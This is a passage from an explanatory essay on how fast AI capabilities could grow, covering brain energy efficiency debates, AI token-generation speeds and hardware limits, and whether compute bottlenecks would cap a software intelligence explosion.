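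Jacob Cannell, a GPU programmer who has also studied neuroscience, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), arguing that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a computer of its size. He argued that takeoff could be faster if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, because AI that matched it would still have a millionfold improvement in hardware ahead, which an intelligence explosion could achieve in a short time. If the brain is already near the limit, AI will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time it matches the brain.

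Cannell's case starts with the synapse, the junction between two neurons. A synapse does something like a multiplication, using an analog signal made of many separate ions. Random variation in the number of ions blurs the signal, so a precise signal needs many of them. Cannell estimated that a synapse needs about 100,000 ions to match an 8-bit multiplication, which would take roughly 10⁻¹⁵ joules. This would explain the thousands of ions that Yudkowsky saw as waste. Cannell also estimated that the brain, which runs on about 10 watts, needs between 0.1 and 1 watt for its wiring and about the same for its synapses.

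Cannell's own figures can be used to check both claims. He counts about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, and counts each activation as one to ten simple operations. By his figures, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second on 10 watts.

| | 8-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Rubin GPU, with cooling | 6 × 10¹² |
| Human brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| CMOS ceiling | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
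| Landauer limit, ten erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On these numbers, the brain is 300,000 to 3 million times below the Landauer limit, so Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is reasonable. The brain is also 12 to 120 times below the CMOS ceiling, a larger gap than Cannell suggested but much closer to his view than to a factor of half a million. Much of the dispute is about which limit to use.

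The brain's position in the table is the least certain of the four, because a synaptic event, unlike a FLOP, has no precise meaning. A person multiplying numbers by hand is far less efficient than a pocket calculator, so the comparison makes sense only if an artificial neural network needs about one multiplication per synaptic event to think as well as a brain, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Objections from physics

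In the LessWrong forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) objected that Cannell had mistaken engineering problems for laws of physics. A reliable bit does need a higher energy barrier, but a computer can in principle recover that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Physics also doesn't require a brain to multiply with analog signals. DaemonicSigil estimated that multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally needs at most about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

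Cannell replied that every conventional computer does lose all of that energy, and that nobody can build a multiplier like the one DaemonicSigil described. Ho and colleagues' estimate supports him. An 8-bit operation at their CMOS ceiling takes about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, almost exactly what Cannell calculated for a synapse using a very different method. DaemonicSigil is right about physics in general, but Cannell's number is fair for the kind of digital chip that manufacturers know how to make.

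Like the objectors, the physicist David Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because a neuron uses such complicated machinery to send one bit along a fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). He notes that some other processes in cells, such as building proteins, are very efficient.

Cannell's account of wires held up less well. He pictured a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each holding a bit and using something like the Landauer energy to pass it on. This gives 0.01 to 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what wires on real chips use, and he took the match as evidence that chips were near a fundamental limit.

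Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles that copy and erase bits. Byrnes considered a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal crosses the wire so quickly that the voltage rises along its whole length together. Neighbouring tiles therefore never hold different bits, and nothing is copied or erased along the way.

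Byrnes also attributed the energy that wires use to their voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the electrical noise in a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is much simpler. Energy grows with the square of voltage, so the wires use something like 500,000 times more energy than they need. Avoiding this would take billions of microscopic voltage converters, or a new switch that works at a millivolt, such as a tiny mechanical contact. Researchers have demonstrated some of these ideas in the laboratory. Byrnes thought they broke no laws of physics but wasn't "particularly holding [his] breath" for a commercial version.

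A commenter called spxtr gave a commercially available coaxial cable as a counterexample. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of this cable, about 0.09 watts comes out and the rest becomes heat. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel allows about 160 billion bits per second over that cable. At that rate, the loss is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the bottom of Cannell's range.

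Cannell then said he regretted the word "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between size and energy, in which a thick cable can use less energy than his figure but won't fit on a chip. He still thought it significant that evolution and engineers, working with completely different materials, had ended up with similar losses. Byrnes attributed the match between the tile model and real chips to coincidence. His own formula, based on voltage and capacitance, gives about the same number and shows how to lower it.

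The argument about cooling was also weak. Cannell calculated that a brain a tenth as wide, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvins. His formula assumes that heat escapes only by radiation, as in empty space, but blood cools the brain and air or liquid cools a chip. He replied that the temperatures were only an illustration and that what matters is the heat leaving each square metre of surface. But by his own figures, GPUs already give off nearly a thousand times as much heat per square metre as the brain. The need for cooling may well explain why brains are the size they are without preventing engineers from packing a machine more tightly.

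### The prize and Cannell's reply

In April 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's work. His post, *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, drew more than 100 detailed comments. His *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) named three winners, who received $150 each: DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS paper. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

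All three had argued against Cannell, but the contest didn't settle who was right, because Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, judged whether people had brought new and substantial technical arguments, not whether those arguments were correct. He had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but he came out much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design were sensible.

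Cannell's main defence was that he had been discussing conventional computers, the kind people can build now and in the near future, and that his critics had attacked a claim he never made. He agreed that reversible machines could do better, and conceded that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" every time. He was arguing against a particular story, which he described in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), in which an AI on ordinary GPUs rewrites its own code, becomes vastly more efficient, and kills everyone with nanotechnology within days or even hours. He said he could reject that story without ruling out every future invention, and compared this to showing that one planned nuclear test won't set fire to the atmosphere.

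The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it has less to do with takeoff speed. An AI that rewrites its code on existing GPUs doesn't change the energy those GPUs use per operation, whether or not the brain is efficient. Any sudden gain would have to come from software. Cannell argues that the brain's software is efficient too, because AI progressed much as he expected from treating the brain as a general learning machine. He admits that this part of his case is softer and less quantitative, and no law of thermodynamics supports it.

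Over a longer period, an AI could design new hardware, so what it can invent becomes important. Cannell's critics objected that he assumed the AI would be limited to today's technology. He actually assumed that exotic hardware would take a long time to develop, and he expected fast but fairly smooth progress towards the 2040s. If he is right about that, chips have room to improve by around 200-fold, far less than a million-fold.

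### Brains the size of a factory

Another reply to Cannell was that the brain's efficiency hardly matters, because someone who wants a more powerful AI can build it the size of a factory. A brain uses 10 watts, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses ten million times as much.

The arithmetic mostly supports this. The 40,000 Rubin chips at such a site have a combined peak of 6.4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. If a brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, that equals 640,000 to 6.4 million brains. Poor efficiency brings the total below ten million, but it is still very large.

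Cannell answered in 2023 that building on this scale takes time, and that NVIDIA wasn't yet making a million top-end GPUs a year. Supply has grown since then, and the AI chips shipped since 2022 together have as much memory bandwidth as about 21 million H100s.

Cost is a fairer test than raw power, because an AI that uses much more power than a brain could still be cheap enough to take over a great deal of human work. If an AI with the abilities of one skilled person used a thousand times as much power as a brain, it would need 10 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1 an hour, which few employers would consider expensive. If it used a million times as much power as a brain, the electricity would cost $1,000 an hour, and people would be cheaper for most work.

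*A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) argues that AI would be so inefficient that the energy use of semiconductor chips would prevent superintelligence, since such a system would have to outdo a large population of brains. Its benchmark was the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in biological detail. Neural networks don't need to copy that detail. The models that already do part of Anthropic's research run in ordinary data centres and don't simulate ions or cell membranes. Energy may still limit how many such systems the world can run, but the energy needed to simulate a brain is a bad guide to that limit.

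A larger machine can also run more copies of a model without running each one faster. Cannell estimated that holding a brain-sized model in memory would take about 1,000 2021-era GPUs. Those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies at once, each no faster than a person.

Energy efficiency becomes more important as chips get cheaper, because the price of a computation can't fall below the cost of its electricity. A computation of 10²⁷ FLOP on Rubin chips at their peak 16-bit rate uses about $17 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the CMOS ceiling, the same computation would use about $95,000 of electricity.

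Energy efficiency also matters where power is hard to get. A company that can't get a second 100-megawatt grid connection can still double the AI it runs at its first site if its next chips do twice as much computation per joule. With chips at the CMOS ceiling, that one site could do roughly the work of 200 such sites today.

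## How much faster than a person could an AI think?

Some arguments for a very fast takeoff depend on a single AI working through a chain of thought thousands or millions of times faster than a person. In 2026, ordinary AI services write about 15 to 20 times as fast as a person types, and the fastest write several hundred times as fast or more. Whole tasks speed up less, because writing is only part of most tasks.

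### The speed explosion

Yudkowsky (1996) made the classic argument in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for futurists. Computer power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves computer programs, it doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then half a year, and the infinite series adds up to four years, as in Solomonoff's thought experiment. He wrote that this needed only "recursive Moore's Law".

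Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a speed explosion and credits Solomonoff with the original version. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion because a machine could get faster without having better ideas. The two would reinforce each other. If each generation were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would eventually stop the process, but thinks human thought is unlikely to be close to that limit.

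Other subscribers objected within two days. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed an argument. Leitl (1996) thought progress was already levelling off and pointed out that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends, and his 1996 essay on it is now labelled "obsolete", as Chalmers notes.

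The argument works only if serial speed keeps doubling. It was doubling in 1996, but the top clock rate of desktop processors has doubled only about once since 2003. If each doubling took 20 subjective years instead of two, the series would add up to 40 years. The voltage limit gives no reason to expect the doublings to continue.

Throughput has kept doubling, but this adds more machine researchers without making each one think faster. Twice as many researchers halve the time to the next doubling only if they can divide all of the work. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and 10% of that time is spent on steps that must happen in order. Then no doubling can take less than 0.2 years, and a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings, takes 7.6 years. Throughput still grows extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite.

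### Clock ticks and neurons

People also argue for very fast AI by comparing chips with brain cells. A neuron fires up to about 100 times a second and a GPU goes through at least a billion clock cycles in the same time, which seems to make the GPU ten million times as fast. Ege Erdil criticised this comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024).

A chip does very little in a single clock cycle. On NVIDIA's A100, reaching the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles, and the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if it is large enough to use the chip's arithmetic units efficiently. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, 100 microseconds is 141,000 cycles.

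A large language model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, those 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds. Since the model has to finish each token before it can start the next, it writes at most 50 tokens a second. The chip can handle many requests at once, but each of them still gets at most 50 tokens a second.

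At that speed, the model takes 10,000 sequential steps a second, which is 100 times a neuron's top firing rate, not ten million times. Even the factor of 100 is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many rounds of firing are equivalent to one layer of the model.

Erdil preferred to compare output. He estimated that a model producing 50 tokens a second writes about 20 words a second, while a quick typist writes perhaps one. By contrast, computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten orders of magnitude faster than people do. He concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, which is hard to reconcile with his own estimate that they write about 20 times faster.

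A commenter answered that whenever AI can do a task, it does it far faster than people. Erdil gave chess in 1997 as a counterexample. A program on an ordinary computer could then match the top humans only if it had far more time to think. Today's models can also take more time to produce better answers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows that OpenAI's model takes about four and a half minutes to begin its answer at its highest reasoning setting and about three seconds at its lowest.

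### Why a faster answer costs more

Erdil estimated 50 tokens a second for a chip doing its arithmetic efficiently. At the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same 200 steps take 0.9 milliseconds. That would allow 1,100 tokens a second, though most of the arithmetic units would be idle.

The chip also has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting limit for a single user:

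tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the weights

A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights takes up 4 gigabytes, so a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can generate about 19 tokens per second. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the bandwidth of one H100 would allow only 24 tokens per second.

Dividing the weights among several GPUs shortens the reading time, but the GPUs then have to exchange partial results. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out the balance. He counts four exchanges per layer and assumes that each takes longer as the number of GPUs, N, increases:

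time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + weights / (N × bandwidth)

For Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the formula gives these times on H100s. The first row is theoretical because the model doesn't fit in one H100's memory.

| GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | none | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
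| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |

Adding more GPUs beyond 26 slows the model down. Erdil also finds that a model's maximum speed falls with roughly the square root of its number of weights. A model 100 times larger would therefore write about ten times more slowly on the same kind of hardware, so making an AI more capable by making it bigger also makes it slower.

Software can get around part of this limit. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If the large model accepts each token with 80% probability, a draft of five yields about 3.4 tokens per pass. Erdil estimates that speculative decoding doubles the speed of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token.

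A company can also serve more users by giving each one less speed. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA, modelled 128 GPU-like chips running Llama 3 70B. With a single user, the chips could write about 2,100 tokens a second. They could instead serve nearly 20,000 users at 42 tokens a second each, producing about 390 times as many tokens in total. Near the top speed, cutting each user's rate by about 7%, from 2,059 tokens a second to 1,913, allows nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

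These speeds are much higher than Erdil's, mainly because Davies and colleagues assumed that 128 chips could exchange results in 1.5 microseconds, while Erdil's formula gives about 20 microseconds. Even assuming this faster exchange, they found that exceeding 10,000 tokens a second would require smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms.

Measured costs and list prices show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $50 per million output tokens, with Fast mode at twice the price and slower batch processing at half. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the standard service at 47 tokens a second in live traffic, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists Fast mode at 84, so customers pay twice as much per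 token for 1.8 times the speed.

### The fastest services of 2025 and 2026

The fastest services avoid most of the traffic to separate memory chips. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and puts 44 gigabytes of memory next to the chip's 900,000 cores. *How Cerebras serves GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second* (Cerebras, 2026) gives this memory's total bandwidth as 21 petabytes per second, roughly 1,000 times that of a Rubin GPU. A large model occupies several wafers, each of which holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next.

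OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on this hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. According to Cerebras, the model has the same weights and precision as on GPUs. Six months earlier, users had to accept a weaker model to get high speed. The programmer Simon Willison tried GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI advertised at 1,000 tokens a second, and found that the slower full model drew a much better picture of a pelican on a bicycle. OpenAI has since opened Ultrafast mode to all users of GPT-6 Astra.

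Independent tests confirm speeds in this range. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. That was 6.7 times the speed of the best GPU service and 23 times the median. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) reports about 3,000 tokens a second for OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120B, and a year later Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports over 4,400 for the same model on newer hardware.

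The last column below shows how long each service would take to write 500,000 tokens, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day.

| Model and service | Weights | Tokens per second | Time for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Undisclosed | 47 | 3 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | Undisclosed | 84 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Undisclosed | Up to 750 | 11 minutes |
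| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 1 trillion | 981 | 8.5 minutes |
| gpt-oss-120B, Cerebras CS-4 | 120 billion | 4,400 | 2 minutes |

By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode writes an eight-hour day's worth of research in about 12 minutes. But researchers also spend time waiting for programs to run, and a faster language model doesn't shorten that wait. Cerebras found that Ultrafast mode finished a set of legal, financial and engineering tasks only 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, it was 6.9 times as fast. If tokens arrived 14 times as fast throughout, Amdahl's law implies that writing them took up about 88% of the standard service's time on the legal, financial and engineering tasks. A model that wrote instantly would then finish those tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard service.

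In August 2026 Cerebras announced the CS-4, which runs the same silicon at twice the clock rate. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) show in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that this raises each wafer's power use from 23 kilowatts to more than 40 and requires a new power and cooling system. They expect the CS-4 to reach nearly 4,000 tokens a second on the most capable models, against a realistic 100 on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. This may be optimistic, since their figure for the previous system was 2,000, well above the 750 that OpenAI offers on it. In *Introducing Cerebras CS-4*, Cerebras (2026) promises over 1,000 tokens a second for models with more than 10 trillion weights, extrapolating from internal tests.

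This speed requires a large investment because each wafer has little memory. Xie and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.6 trillion weights and a very long input would need about 20 wafers to run at all, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. They estimate an upfront cost of over $20 million and a power supply of 1 megawatt.

### Custom hardware and the speed of light

In a reply to Erdil's 2024 post, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that the limits Erdil described come from sharing hardware. A GPU uses the same arithmetic units for every layer in turn. A machine built for one model could give every weight its own multiplier, just as each synapse in the brain has its own physical connection. The engineer estimated that such a machine could run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

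The engineer calculated that a model with 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, would need 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. The true figure is about twice that, because he started from a performance rating that applies only when half the weights are zero. With a single user, most of this silicon would sit idle at any moment, because the signal passes through one layer at a time. He agreed that slower, shared machines earn more from the same silicon and power.

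Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit a machine this big. Giving a brain-sized model 10¹⁵ multipliers would take about 2 square kilometres of silicon. A signal needs more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so one clock for the whole machine could tick at most about 300,000 times a second. The engineer said he would use thousands of separate chips, each with its own fast clock, and connect them with optical links. This would keep the multipliers fast, but Erdil pointed out that each token would still have to wait for signals to travel between the chips.

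Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. If a model has 200 sequential steps and a signal has to cross the whole machine once in each, the travel time alone sets these limits:

| Width of machine | One crossing | Cycles of a 2 GHz clock | 200 crossings | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.3 nanoseconds | 7 | 0.67 microseconds | 1.5 million |
| 100 metres | 330 nanoseconds | 670 | 67 microseconds | 15,000 |

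Light travels a third slower in optical fibre, which lowers the limits to about 1 million and 10,000. Designers could raise these limits by placing successive layers side by side, so that most signals travel only a short distance.

These limits would allow a machine to think much faster than the brain. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in the 10 milliseconds between two firings of a fast neuron. The limits would also allow a machine a metre wide to run much faster than today's hardware, where the delay comes mostly from electronics. Xie and colleagues report a delay between Cerebras wafers of 5 microseconds on the older system and 2 to 3 on the new one, hundreds of times longer than light needs to travel a metre. A model spread over 20 wafers needs about 20 such transfers per token. At 5 microseconds each, the transfers would limit it to 10,000 tokens a second even if computation on the wafers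 took no time.

A compact machine has shorter delays but is harder to cool. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the essayist Gwern Branwen quotes the programmer John Carmack imagining a machine that uses a gigawatt of power in a swimming pool of coolant. Branwen lists other ways to increase speed, such as building the weights into the chip, merging layers, and inventing a programming language that needs far fewer tokens. One coding task took a Cerebras system 1.5 seconds, and Branwen wouldn't be surprised if all the improvements together cut this to 10 milliseconds, which is 150 times faster.

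That number is a guess, and it depends partly on Branwen's idea of chips running at 100 GHz. That speed looks unachievable, since overclockers have reached only about 9 GHz even with liquid helium. Most of his other suggestions don't need a faster clock, though some could make the model less capable. They support his broader point that no law of nature limits a machine to the speed of human thought.

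### When thinking isn't the slow part

Faster thinking shortens only the part of research that is spent thinking. OpenAI reports that its researchers often launched a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and that with Ultrafast mode they can go through several rounds in a working day. This is possible only if the experiments themselves are short. If a team thinks for 8 hours and its experiments run for 16, an AI that thinks 40 times as fast cuts the cycle from 24 hours to just over 16.

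Faster thinking helps much less when most of a project's time is spent waiting. A week of design followed by a 90-day training run takes 97 days, or a little over 90 if the AI does the design 40 times as fast. If engineers take a year to design a chip factory and three years to build it, the same AI would shorten the project from four years to just over three, because construction would take as long as before.

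*Can intelligence explode* (Hutter, 2012) compares what participants in a speed explosion would experience with what outsiders would see. To an AI thinking 40 times as fast as a person, a 90-day training run would seem to last about ten years. The AI could spend that time checking the run for mistakes and planning the next one, which would help if better planning could replace some experiments.

Speed matters more in a direct contest, where the opponent sets the pace. Branwen's examples include stock trading, where a slightly faster firm can win most of the trades. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors every time, because the camera detects the person's shape early enough for the hand to form the winning one.

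## Can AI software keep improving if the supply of chips is fixed?

If a company automated all its research but got no new hardware, its software would keep improving for some time. The dispute is about whether each improvement would come sooner than the last, as an intelligence explosion requires, or whether progress would slow because the company couldn't test its ideas fast enough. An AI that thinks 40 times as fast as a person still has to wait for its experiments, which need chips. Nobody has reliably measured how well research labour can replace research compute in AI, and one attempt to estimate it produced two opposite answers.

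### Why experiments could hold research back

Machine learning researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and look at the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't contribute directly to a released model, and 10% for final training runs.

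A large workforce of AI researchers could learn more from the same chips by planning each experiment more carefully, running it on a smaller model and stopping it as soon as it was clearly failing. But they could remove only a limited amount of waste, and after that the number of experiments would stop growing.

That alone would leave progress fast but steady. Sceptics also expect progress to slow down, because ideas get harder to find. For example, removing duplicate text from the training data was an easy gain that developers can't repeat. If each new idea takes more experiments than the last, a fixed number of experiments per month produces fewer and fewer ideas.

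### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists have a standard formula for production with two inputs that can partly replace each other. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies it to AI research:

pace = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r)

K is research compute and L is research labour, human and artificial, each as a multiple of its present amount. The result is the pace of software progress as a multiple of today's pace. The weight a reflects how much compute initially matters relative to labour, and r describes how easily one can replace the other.

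The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how strongly a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because compute is a poor replacement for researchers.

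When r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as labour L grows, so with compute fixed at K = 1, the pace of progress can't exceed a^(1/r) however much labour is added. The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour, using Davidson's assumption that a = 0.5.

| r | Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
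| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The top row matches Amdahl's law for a program in which half the work can run in parallel. In the bottom row, the pace grows with the square root of labour, without limit. The rows differ enormously at a million times the labour but very little at ten times, so a company that has only begun to automate its research would find it hard to tell which row describes it.

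The ceiling also depends on a, the starting weight on compute. With r = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 if compute and labour start with equal weight, 2.8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight, and 16 if it has one-third. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a should be close to compute's share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models, which suggests that a is above one half and the ceilings are lower than Davidson's.

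Even a low ceiling on the pace of software progress would allow a fast takeoff if ideas didn't get harder to find. Forethought roughly guesses that software could improve by another twelve orders of magnitude. That would take twelve years at Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold gain per year, and about two years at 5.7 times that pace. The ceiling matters much more if ideas do get harder to find, because a company already at its top speed couldn't speed up to compensate.

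### Evidence borrowed from factories

The research group Epoch AI made a well-known version of the bottleneck argument in a post that Davidson quotes. Its researchers knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. This corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a top speed five or six times today's. Epoch concluded that a software explosion would end before improving efficiency tenfold.

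Davidson couldn't work out how Epoch got from the elasticity to that last claim, but he took the general argument seriously. He reports that estimates of r from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the top speed between about 2 and 100 times today's. He gives several reasons to doubt that these estimates apply to AI.

The economists' data cover a narrow range. In a typical study, the amount of labour per unit of capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply it by thousands or more. Economists chose the formula largely because its mathematics is convenient, and nobody has tested it that far out. This is a good reason to distrust a top speed of six, but it applies equally to any other number the formula gives.

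The estimates also tend to rise when economists study longer periods. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff can't make good use of the extra workers at first, but its managers can redesign the work over the years. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is why r looks negative in the short run and close to zero in the long run. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days or weeks. That may be possible, but they would have to find out which new ways of working were effective, and some of that would take experiments too.

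Factory data also provide little information about the effect of smarter workers. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every employee at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is slightly above the ceiling of 5.7 even though the company would have no additional staff or chips. If they are right, either r is closer to zero than in manufacturing or talent helps in a way that the formula leaves out, such as by getting more information from each experiment. Their guesses are weak evidence, though, because the survey was so small and no such company has ever existed.

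### Cheap experiments and large ones

Davidson puts more weight on the argument that the real input is experiments, and that software progress reduces the computation each experiment needs. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models. The number of experiments would then grow during a software explosion, even with a fixed number of chips.

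A sceptic can answer that only large experiments matter, because methods that work in small models often fail in big ones. Better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest model. If training becomes twice as efficient, the company can train a better model on the same chips, but it then has to test ideas on better models too, so each test takes as much computing as before.

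Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the decade before he wrote. If such experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the extreme view that only near-frontier experiments matter, but weaker evidence against a milder version, because the number of researchers and total compute were both growing rapidly and could have hidden the effect of having fewer such experiments.

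He also asks what would happen if a company today had trillions of superintelligent researchers but no additional chips. He finds it implausible that software would improve less than ten times as fast, and somewhat implausible that the speedup would be less than 30 times. The researchers could invent better methods, optimise every part of the existing software and learn more from small tests. They might also find a route that needs few experiments, such as building better tools around a finished model or using a model's own work to produce its training data. The formula assumes that research is limited by its scarcest input. But if there are several separate routes to better AI, one that isn't short of compute would be enough for fast progress.

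This reasoning led Davidson to put r between −0.2 and 0. It rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could say the top speed really is low. On balance, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training could grow by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

The speedup needed to gain five orders of magnitude in a year depends on how fast software is already improving. If software currently triples effective compute each year, progress would have to be more than ten times as fast, well above the ceiling of 5.7 that Epoch's figure implies. If software gives a tenfold gain each year, as Epoch has since estimated, progress would have to be five times as fast. That is just under the ceiling, but a company would need a huge amount of labour to get so close to it, and ideas would keep getting harder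 to find.

### Four laboratories and two answers

AI companies' spending offers more direct evidence than factories do. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses annual data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations in total. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have bought far more of it per employee in response.

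A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. When this elasticity is above 1, labour and compute can replace each other well enough that a fixed supply of compute does not cap the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computation as the input with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, even an unlimited number of new researchers would add nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

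The two estimates differ because computation became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of the size of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the period. If compute is measured in FLOP, its price was falling, and buyers spend a larger share on something that gets cheaper when it can replace other things they buy. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, its price was rising, and the larger share suggests that companies couldn't manage without it.

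Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. The first is supported by somewhat better data. But if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

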